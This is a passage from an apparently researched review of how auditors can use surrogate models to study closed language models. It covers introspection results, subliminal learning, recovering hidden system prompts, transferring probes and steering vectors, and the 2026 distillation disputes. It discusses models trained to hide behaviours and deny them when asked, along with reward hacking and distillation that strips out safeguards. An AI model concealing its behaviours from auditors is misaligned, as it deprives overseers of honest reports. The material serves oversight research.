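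*AuditBench* (2026) could provide targets for a more realistic test. Its developers trained a collection of models to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them when asked. One team could train surrogates on these models' answers, and another could examine the surrogates without knowing what to look for. The results might depend on how the developers planted the behaviours, since *AuditBench* reports that some training methods produce models that are easier to audit.

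### Predicting a model from outside

Another model may not be able to learn everything about a target from its behaviour, even with many examples. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to predict facts about their own responses, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt, without first writing the response or any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of task.

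Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they exchanged roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data barely helped GPT-4o predict Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

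GPT-4o, the outside model, was especially poor at predicting Llama's uncertainty. On one task, after training, Llama's predictions of how often it would give each answer were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's predictions for Llama were off by 21.3 points, only slightly better than Llama's own predictions before training, which were off by 23.0. The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, which suggests that Llama used information that its recorded answers did not reveal.

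#### Introspection or similarity

Binder and colleagues concluded that models can introspect, meaning that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They suggest that a model may work out internally what it would write and then read off its second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could do this without monitoring its own thinking.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model's advantage over another in predicting its own behavior could come from ordinary differences between the two, such as their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics found models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that their advantage in predicting themselves is no larger than this similarity would suggest.

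An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view a model unlike the target has trouble predicting it. If similarity is the explanation, the auditor may get better results by starting the surrogate from a model close to the target. The experiment may understate what surrogates can do, because GPT-4o learned to answer questions about Llama's responses, whereas a surrogate learns to write the responses. An auditor can read the second character of what the surrogate writes.

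#### When outside models do as well

A model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour also disappears on some behaviours that matter more to auditors. Binder and colleagues tested how well models could predict whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two small models whether particular changes to a prompt would change their behaviour. Each model learned from test results about itself and, in a separate run, from results about the other model. The models' predictions about each other were as good as their predictions about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

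Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a larger study whose main comparison involved no fine-tuning. They measured how often 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, behaved in certain ways across nine sets of tests, then asked the models to predict those rates. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The other models' predictions about themselves correlated slightly better with its behaviour, at 0.35, and the average of those models' measured behaviour correlated at 0.53.

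That last figure covers large differences between behaviours. Other models' behaviour predicted a model's reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) with a correlation of 0.89, and its accuracy on exam subjects with one of 0.83. For agents' violations of company policy, the correlation was −0.09. An auditor can therefore learn a lot about some failures from an existing open model, without training a surrogate, but needs evidence from the target itself for behaviours on which models differ.

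### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In one experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a student on the rest. After training, the student was more likely than before to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal.

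Their explanation was that the teacher and student had started from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses a little algebra. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any set of inputs, their outputs then differ by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

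Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different *J*, so this guarantee would not apply.

#### Transfer between different models

Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger, but it can occur without them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. Most of the students were versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. Control students learned from sequences written by models without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

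| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely have put more than about 4% of students above every control, so even the transfer between architectures was real. But it was far weaker than transfer within the same model, and the median covers only the 14% of students that exceeded every control. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

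The advantage of using the same model was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the different model was a more effective teacher than one built from the student's own starting model. But most auditors get only text, so the table is closer to their situation. Their data would usually be ordinary writing rather than numbers, which may help traits pass between models. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through natural text, even after researchers had filtered the text.

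#### The steering-vector explanation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) saying that it loved cats, and calculated how this changed its activations on average. After a student model was trained on numbers the teacher had generated, its activations had shifted in a similar direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference for cats.

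This account predicts which traits will spread. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the original model didn't create a preference for the animal, and students didn't pick up that preference either. The account could also explain why traits transfer weakly between models, since different models represent the same concept with different directions in their activations.

Other results are less consistent. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning needed a particular kind of optimiser, but Tang and colleagues produced it without one. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students behaved as if they had a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference. Students of teachers with a system prompt acquired the preference but didn't behave this way. The two teams used different models,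 which may explain the disagreement.

Hadley and Gultepe also added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights before the experiment. This made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They infer that accidental connections between numbers and animals carry the signal, and that a student can pick it up only if it has the same connections.

#### Consequences for auditors

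A surrogate from another model family may miss a trait that the target has, so not finding the trait in the surrogate is weak evidence that the target lacks it. This is another reason to start from the target's own base model where possible, though developers of leading closed systems rarely release base model weights.

A surrogate that shares the target's starting model is more likely to acquire the trait, as an auditor wants. But the auditor may find nothing in the training data that explains the trait, and so can't use the data to confirm that it came from the target. The trait could instead have come from the starting model. To rule this out, the auditor can train a control surrogate on the unmodified model's answers, as Tang and colleagues did, and then test the target directly for the trait.

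The surrogate may also acquire a different trait from the target's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed a student's preferences among 30 options, such as colours or cities. In 75% of cases, another option, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's preferred option. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald increased the student's preference for green more than for emerald. An auditor who finds an unexpected preference in a surrogate should therefore test the target for related preferences too.

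#### Recovering a hidden prompt

An auditor may be able to find a trait in the target's answers even if the surrogate doesn't acquire it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, leave the open model's weights alone and search for the system prompt that would make it most likely to write the target's answers. If the target is the same model with a hidden system prompt *s*\*, the average loss under any other prompt *s* is

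loss(*s*) = constant + KL(*s*\*, *s*)

The KL term measures how much the model's responses differ under the two prompts. It is zero when the responses are the same and positive otherwise, so the true prompt gives the lowest loss.

It is impossible to try every prompt, so the SALVE method starts with a list of numbers in place of the prompt's words and adjusts it until the model predicts the answers well. It then has the model put the list into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. From number sequences alone, SALVE identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven methods that searched for the words more directly never did.

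SALVE also identified traits from datasets that had failed to pass them on to a student through ordinary training, so the data still contained evidence of them. The method suits a company chatbot that runs on a known open model with secret instructions. It is less clear how well it would work on a target with private weights, though in a separate test Hu and colleagues used one model to identify traits such as sycophancy in data that another model had selected.

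## Whether a surrogate's internals say anything about the target's

How far an auditor can rely on a surrogate's internals to resemble the target's depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Chlenski and colleagues found that an open language model can sometimes identify the sentence that matters most to a closed model's answer. However, two models can agree closely on internal measurements, such as attention, that barely help explain either model's answers.

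### Different internals behind the same outputs

One program might calculate (*a* + *b*)² by adding the numbers and squaring the total, and another by working out *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². Given 3 and 4, both return 49, but the first produces a 7 along the way, while the second produces 9, 24 and 16. Someone who found the 7 in the first program and reported it as a step in the second would be wrong, and querying the programs could not reveal the mistake because their outputs always match.

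Two neural networks can produce the same outputs through different steps, and they can also carry out the same steps in different coordinates. As in the output layer, rotating the internal state changes every number in it but leaves the outputs the same if the next layer reverses the rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the normalisation step in current language models rules out most other changes of coordinates, such as stretching some directions more than others. But a rotation is enough to make a direction that represents dishonesty in one model meaningless in another.

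Nearly identical outputs don't guarantee similar internals. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still represent their inputs in dissimilar ways. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and the paper suggests that larger models may tend to have more similar representations.

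### The geometry of an attribution

The log-odds for yes over no equal *z* · *v*, where *z* is the model's final internal state and *v* = *u*(yes) − *u*(no) is the readout direction. If removing a sentence changes the state from *z* to *z*′, the resulting change in log-odds is

attribution = *z* · *v* − *z*′ · *v* = Δ*z* · *v*

where Δ*z* = *z* − *z*′ is the internal change. A dot product equals the lengths of the two lists multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle between them:

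attribution = |Δ*z*| × |*v*| × cos θ

The length of *v* is fixed for a given model and pair of answers. A sentence's attribution therefore depends on how far removing it moves the internal state and how much of that movement is along the readout direction.

Suppose two models each have an internal state of two numbers and the same readout direction, (2, 0). Both start with log-odds of 2 for yes. Removing a sentence moves their states equally far, but in different directions.

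| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal change | (1.5, 2) | (0, 2.5) |
| Size of the change | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cosine with the readout direction | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attribution | 2.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 3 | 2.5 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Probability of yes, before and after | 88%, 27% | 88%, 88% |

The sentence determines model A's answer but has no effect on model B's. An auditor who measured only the size of the internal change would conclude that the sentence mattered equally to both models.

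### Four levels of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They measured fidelity at four levels:

- **Prediction fidelity** is how well one model's log-odds match another's across prompts.
- **Attribution fidelity** is how well the models' attributions match when the same parts of the prompts are removed.
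- **Mechanistic fidelity** is how well internal measurements match. The researchers used attention (how much the model draws on each part of the input), the size of the internal change and its cosine with the readout direction.
- **Cross-level fidelity** is how well the surrogate's internal measurements predict the target's attributions.

Prediction and attribution fidelity require only log-probabilities from both models. Cross-level fidelity also requires the surrogate's internals, which an auditor has. Mechanistic fidelity requires the internals of both models, so the researchers could measure it only between the five models they ran themselves.

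The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence at a time, including sentences in the instructions, for a total of 27,516 deletions. The table gives the median R-squared over pairs of models.

| Level | What is compared | Median R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Effect of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
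| Attribution | Effect of removing a word | 0.168 |
| Mechanistic | Attention | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal change | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Cosine with the readout direction | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention and target's attributions | 0.002 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's cosine and target's attributions | 0.257 |

Models often gave similar answers for different reasons. Random variation in the models' outputs did not explain the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity. Across five runs of the test, each model's attributions were consistent enough that attribution agreement between any two models could have reached at least 0.913.

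Some of the agreement on attributions also had little to do with the sentences' content. The researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where each model had given the same answer. R-squared was still 0.175, mainly because removing the question moves any model away from its answer. Among passage sentences alone, R-squared was 0.404 before shuffling and only 0.017 after, which is better evidence that the models were responding to the same content.

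#### Attention and other internal signals

Attention agreed closely between models, but a surrogate's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. One reason is that attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can push a model towards either answer. When the researchers considered only the size of each effect, attention accounted for 20% of the variation overall and about 14% among passage sentences.

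The size of the surrogate's internal change was more informative, accounting for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions to passage sentences. A surrogate's internals can therefore contain evidence about how much a sentence matters to another model, but they are less informative about which answer the sentence supports. The surrogate's own attributions predicted that best, and an auditor can measure them without examining the surrogate's internals.

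Chlenski and colleagues found that the measurements requiring the most access were often the least valid evidence of what influenced the answers, a pattern they call an access-validity inversion. High agreement on an internal measurement can also have a trivial cause. Much of the agreement on the size of the internal change arose because removing an instruction greatly changes every model's internal state.

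### Agreement within each correct answer

As with other comparisons of log-odds, the mix of questions inflates prediction fidelity, because any two competent models have higher log-odds when the correct answer is "true". This shared difference mostly cancels in an attribution, because it exists before and after the deletion. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for the questions with each correct answer.

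| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true", disappears for "false", and reverses when both models are right. In the last two rows the models agree on every answer, because the researchers kept only prompts that both answered correctly. That selection leaves a narrower range of log-odds, which tends to lower R-squared, so the reversal doesn't mean that the models agreed more about reasons than about answers. The table does show that much of the original 0.718 came from agreement on the answer, while agreement on attributions was moderate throughout.

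In their ICML abstract, Chlenski and colleagues call prediction agreement "necessary but insufficient" for applying findings about one model's internals to another. The evidence for "insufficient" is strong, but "necessary" is harder to defend if prediction agreement includes agreement on confidence, since attributions still matched moderately well when confidence hardly matched. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs of models that ranked high on it over all prompts almost always ranked high on attribution fidelity too, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

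The results also depend on what the auditor changes in the prompt. In a separate test on 400 logic questions, the researchers rewrote the instructions instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84, but the R-squared between the changes in their log-odds was below 0.1. A surrogate that reliably identifies which evidence influences the target may still be a poor guide to how the target responds to new instructions.

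### Finding the sentence that matters

Average fidelity can hide prompts on which a surrogate works very well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such prompts using Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. They ranked prompts by "support", their term for how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage.

Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of the top third of cases and 47% of the rest. In the top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen therefore did better than a simple word count, but some of its success came from cases where the relevant sentence was easy to spot.

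The auditor can calculate support from the surrogate alone, so this method could help with targets that return only text. It also worked for five other targets, with matches of 76% to 86% in the top third. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't work for any of the six, because a model can be confident without relying on one particular sentence.

Qwen identified sentences that matter to capable models in general, not only to GPT-4o. On the same top third of prompts, two of the target models typically agreed with each other 78% of the time. Qwen is therefore a good basis for explaining GPT-4o where GPT-4o behaves like other models.

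The method was much less useful for explaining mistakes. When one of the targets gave a wrong answer, it and Qwen agreed on the most influential sentence in 66% to 80% of top-third prompts if Qwen made the same mistake, but in only 40% to 49% if Qwen answered correctly. The method also worked better when the answer was "true", because a passage usually states a true answer in one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

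### What training on the target's answers might change

These surrogates were existing models, like the cheaper stand-ins that Liu, Yu and colleagues used to explain GPT-4o, and none had been trained on the target's outputs. The results therefore don't show how well a surrogate built for the audit would perform.

In principle, training could give a surrogate the right attributions, because a sentence's attribution is just the difference between the model's log-odds with and without that sentence. A surrogate that matched the target's log-odds on every prompt, including those with sentences removed, would have exactly the target's attributions, whatever happened inside it. An auditor could therefore include prompts with sentences removed in the training data. Small effects would still be hard to capture. If the surrogate's log-odds are typically wrong by 0.1, it can reproduce an attribution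 of 2 fairly well, but the errors could exceed an attribution of 0.1.

The same argument doesn't apply to activations, because different internal steps can produce the same outputs. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) notes that a student that learns only from outputs "must infer for itself how to perform the task". The researchers made students' internals more like their teachers' by adding a training objective that compares components of the two models, but this requires access to the teacher's internals.

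#### Evidence from image models

The most direct test would compare a surrogate's internals with the target's before and after training. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) does something similar for image classifiers. It compares small models trained with and without a teacher, using heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. For most of the small models, training with a teacher made the heatmaps focus more on the object as a whole, but with trade-offs in fine detail. This is only indirect evidence of fidelity, because a heatmap can focus on the right object without matching the teacher's.

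*Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps showing which parts of an image a teacher model and its students relied on. One student learned to recognise wading birds from the teacher's outputs alone, and another also learned to match the teacher's activations at several layers. The second student's heatmaps were closer to the teacher's. In some images, it relied on the bird's head and beak as the teacher did, while the student trained only on outputs did not. The second student's advantage grew with less training data. An auditor without access to the target's activations can train only the first kind of student.

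#### Evidence from distilled language models

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, looked for two known GPT-2 circuits in DistilGPT-2, a distilled version of GPT-2 with half as many layers. A circuit is a set of components that work together on a task. One of the two completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a book to" with the right name. GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers found no working version of this circuit in DistilGPT-2.

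The other circuit completes dates, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The student did this correctly 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. A component in the tenth of GPT-2's 12 layers compares the years, and the student had a very similar one in the fifth of its six. An auditor who studied only the student would have correctly described what GPT-2's component does but placed it in the wrong layer.

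In both cases, the student's behaviour was a reasonable guide to whether it had the circuit. But DistilGPT-2 is an unusually favourable example, because its developers started it with half of GPT-2's layers. Some of the resemblance probably comes from those layers rather than from training on GPT-2's outputs, and an auditor can't copy layers from a closed model.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same pair of models on a task that required continuing a sequence of numbers. They found that the student relied more heavily on fewer components than GPT-2 did, and that some of GPT-2's components had no counterpart in the student. The paper reports similar differences in a BERT pair and a Llama pair. Disabling one component may therefore stop a harmful behaviour in a surrogate but not in the target, where other components could keep it going.

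### The convergence hypothesis

A surrogate's internals would be more informative about the target's if capable models tended to develop similar internals even without being trained to imitate each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. The main evidence was that larger models were more alike in which inputs they represented as similar.

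*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can appear more similar than they are. First, many similarity scores rise by chance when the models' internal states have many dimensions and researchers test few inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is higher even if the models are unrelated.

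To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that each state in one model was paired with a random state in the other. They then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best match, to measure how high the score would be by chance. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity between vision and language models largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across models, but the distances between them differed. This similarity is too weak to justify applying precise internal measurements from one model to another.

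Language models from different families may have similar internals. Murphy and Brostow studied 23 models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. They then compared how the models arrange these directions, using a score that is 1 for identical arrangements and about 0 for unrelated ones. In late layers, the average score between families was 0.78. It fell to 0.002 when they shuffled the words, so chance doesn't explain the similarity.

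However, much of the similarity comes from the output layer. The lists of numbers the models use to score words had a similarity of 0.64 on their own, and the remaining layers raised this to 0.78.

This result is compatible with the low attribution fidelity that Chlenski and colleagues found. Murphy and Brostow measured the average effect of a direction over many texts, while an attribution measures the effect of one sentence in one prompt. Two models can relate "dog" to "puppy" in the same way but differ on whether a particular sentence answers a question.

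### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A probe is a simple test that detects a concept in a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They collected the models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts and fitted a linear map that converts one model's activations into another's.

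Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of its above-chance performance has an AUC of 0.90. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Most of these comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance, so the advantage of probes is only a tendency.

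Even within a single model, a direction that detects a concept well may not change behaviour much. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of an ordinary steering vector. A probe can rely on information that the model barely uses to choose its answer. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about what drives the surrogate's behaviour, and even weaker evidence about what drives the target's.

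Other transfer methods have had similar success. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used a rotation to translate steering vectors between models. On the paper's measure of faithfulness, the translated vectors scored on average 5.6 points below the target's own. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to steer models towards 300 others. The rotated vectors' side effects were much like those of the target's own vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78. When each model was steered with its own vector for the same word, the side effects in one were a less reliable guide to those in the other, with a correlation of only about 0.45.

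There is less evidence about features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sadeghi and Becker cite Chen and colleagues, who transferred such autoencoders between models of different sizes in the same family. Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to its student. At matching middle and late layers, the features' activity in the two models correlated at about 0.53, but at one early pair of layers the correlation was almost zero. Chlenski and colleagues suspect that features may transfer poorly between unrelated models, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points don't consistently find the same features.

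The larger problem for an auditor is that all these transfers needed access to both models' internals. An auditor who can collect the target's activations on thousands of texts can train a probe on the target directly. Without those activations, the auditor has a direction in the surrogate and no way to find the corresponding one in the target. Blank and colleagues' finding that a student's activations shift in a similar direction to its teacher's doesn't solve this problem, because their teacher and student were copies of the same open model.

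The transfer results still make some claims about closed models more plausible. If three separately developed models all have a direction that indicates whether a statement is true, a fourth probably has one too, but it may not use that information in the same way.

### Validating one claim at a time

Chlenski and colleagues recommend that auditors test a surrogate on the specific claim they intend to make. Such a test should require no more access to the target than the claim does. For example, the claim that a target relies on a certain sentence concerns only the target's inputs and outputs, so an auditor can test it by removing the sentence from the prompt. If the target returns only text, the auditor can ask the question many times with and without the sentence and count how often the answer changes, although this takes more queries and can miss small changes in confidence.

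Claims about internals are harder to test. In Casper and colleagues' example of a model that may pander to its users' politics, a probe on the surrogate might detect whether a user is conservative or liberal. The target can probably detect this too, since Sadeghi and Becker's probes for other concepts transferred well. But a model can represent a user's politics without this affecting its answers. The auditor would learn more by asking the target the same questions and changing only the politics the user mentions. If the answers shift, the evidence for pandering comes from the target's own behaviour, and the surrogate only suggested the test.

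Some claims have no practical behavioural test, such as the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger. An auditor could instead study several open models, measure how often a finding about one model's internals also holds for the others, and assume that closed models are similar. On BoolQ, this assumption would have worked for attributions, where the median fidelity was 0.399 between two open models and 0.404 between an open model and one available only through an interface. Nobody can check whether it also holds for activations without access to the closed model's activations.

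## Whether auditors can still collect the outputs they need

Every test of a surrogate needs answers from the target, and in 2026 developers made those answers harder to collect. They want to stop competitors from training models on their systems' outputs without permission. An auditor who builds a surrogate does much the same thing for a different purpose, which the developer can't see from the prompts and the account.

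### The distillation disputes of 2026

Anthropic made the first of the year's main accusations in February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

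In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below follow from those totals.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
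| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations the same month in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The US agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but described these campaigns as the core of the companies' AI strategies and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them.

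A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic's figures come from account records that only Anthropic can inspect.

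Anthropic's main argument for stopping distillation is that a company can get much of Claude's ability without its safeguards by distilling it, and others could then use the copy for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In Anthropic's own research, distillation helped a student model gain dangerous abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, given the separate evidence that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's refusals.

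An auditor's surrogate could be dangerous for the same reason. If the auditor publishes the surrogate's weights, or a large set of the target's answers, anyone can use them, including the companies the developer is trying to keep out. But other researchers need this material to repeat the audit.

### How an audit looks to the developer

Anthropic's February account lists the signs of a distillation campaign: a huge number of prompts on a few subjects, highly repetitive wording, and content valuable for training a model. Many audits share at least the repetitive wording. For example, an auditor testing a model for racial bias may send the same patient description thousands of times with small changes. The US agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and an auditor who has just opened an account for a project might well do that.

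Audits usually collect far fewer outputs than distillation campaigns. BAFA, the method in *Audit Me If You Can*, needed a few hundred queries, and AID's experiments used up to 5,000, whereas Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But larger audits can collect as many outputs as smaller campaigns. An audit that looks for failures as rare as one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 answers, twice the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

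The number of queries per account is even less informative. The campaigns described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, and Xiaomi's averaged about 270 because it used more than 1,500 accounts. An auditor who sends 1,000 queries from one account therefore exceeds both averages.

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. An auditor who registers under a real name and asks permission doesn't fit this definition, but an automated classifier may flag the prompts before any employee reads the request. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, the routes an academic auditor would most likely take, because distillers often used them to set up fraudulent accounts.

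### What an auditor loses without log-probabilities

Developers can also make distillation harder for everyone by returning less information. *The Distillation Game* (2026) explains that a student model can learn more from richer outputs. Anything that would make an auditor's surrogate more faithful would therefore probably improve a competitor's copy too.

The newest OpenAI and Google models mostly no longer return log-probabilities. Without them, an auditor can't directly compare the surrogate's log-odds with the target's, measure attributions from a single pair of queries, train the surrogate on soft labels, or run membership tests that need the target's loss on a text.

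The auditor can still estimate log-odds by asking the same question many times, if the interface allows random sampling. But this takes far more queries. If the target answers yes with probability *p*, the standard error of the estimated log-odds after *n* answers is approximately

standard error = 1 / √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

| Target's probability of yes | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
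|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 70% | about 480 |
| 99% | about 10,100 |

Chlenski and colleagues' main test used about 31,000 prompts. Repeating it with this precision on one model that returns text without log-probabilities would take at least 12 million answers, close to the size of the whole MiniMax campaign that Anthropic reported in February. An auditor could use fewer prompts or accept less precision, but would then miss smaller effects. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes an honest audit look more like a distillation campaign.

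### What an auditor loses without full reasoning

When a developer hides its model's reasoning, an auditor can't test whether the surrogate reaches its answers through the same written steps. The surrogate may also be much worse at the task. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports the accuracy of small student models trained on either a teacher model's full reasoning or only its final answers.

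| Student | School mathematics: full reasoning / answers only | Harder mathematics: full reasoning / answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% / 4.2% | 8.2% / 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% / 5.2% | 15.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% / 6.1% | 44.2% / 10.4% |

These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but a surrogate that solves 6% of the problems can't often give the same answers as a target that solves most of them. The loss would probably be smaller for a surrogate that can already reason well, or for tasks that need little reasoning, such as judging whether a review is positive.

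Summaries of a target model's reasoning are a poor replacement for the full reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that they can introduce false statements and obscure important steps. If a surrogate's reasoning differs from the summary, the auditor can't tell whether the surrogate or the summary is inaccurate.

#### The October defences

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the reduction more specifically as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. The two figures describe the same reduction, so the percentage probably refers to Claude's hidden reasoning rather than its ordinary answers,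 which auditors can still collect. The percentage also excludes any distillation that Anthropic failed to detect.

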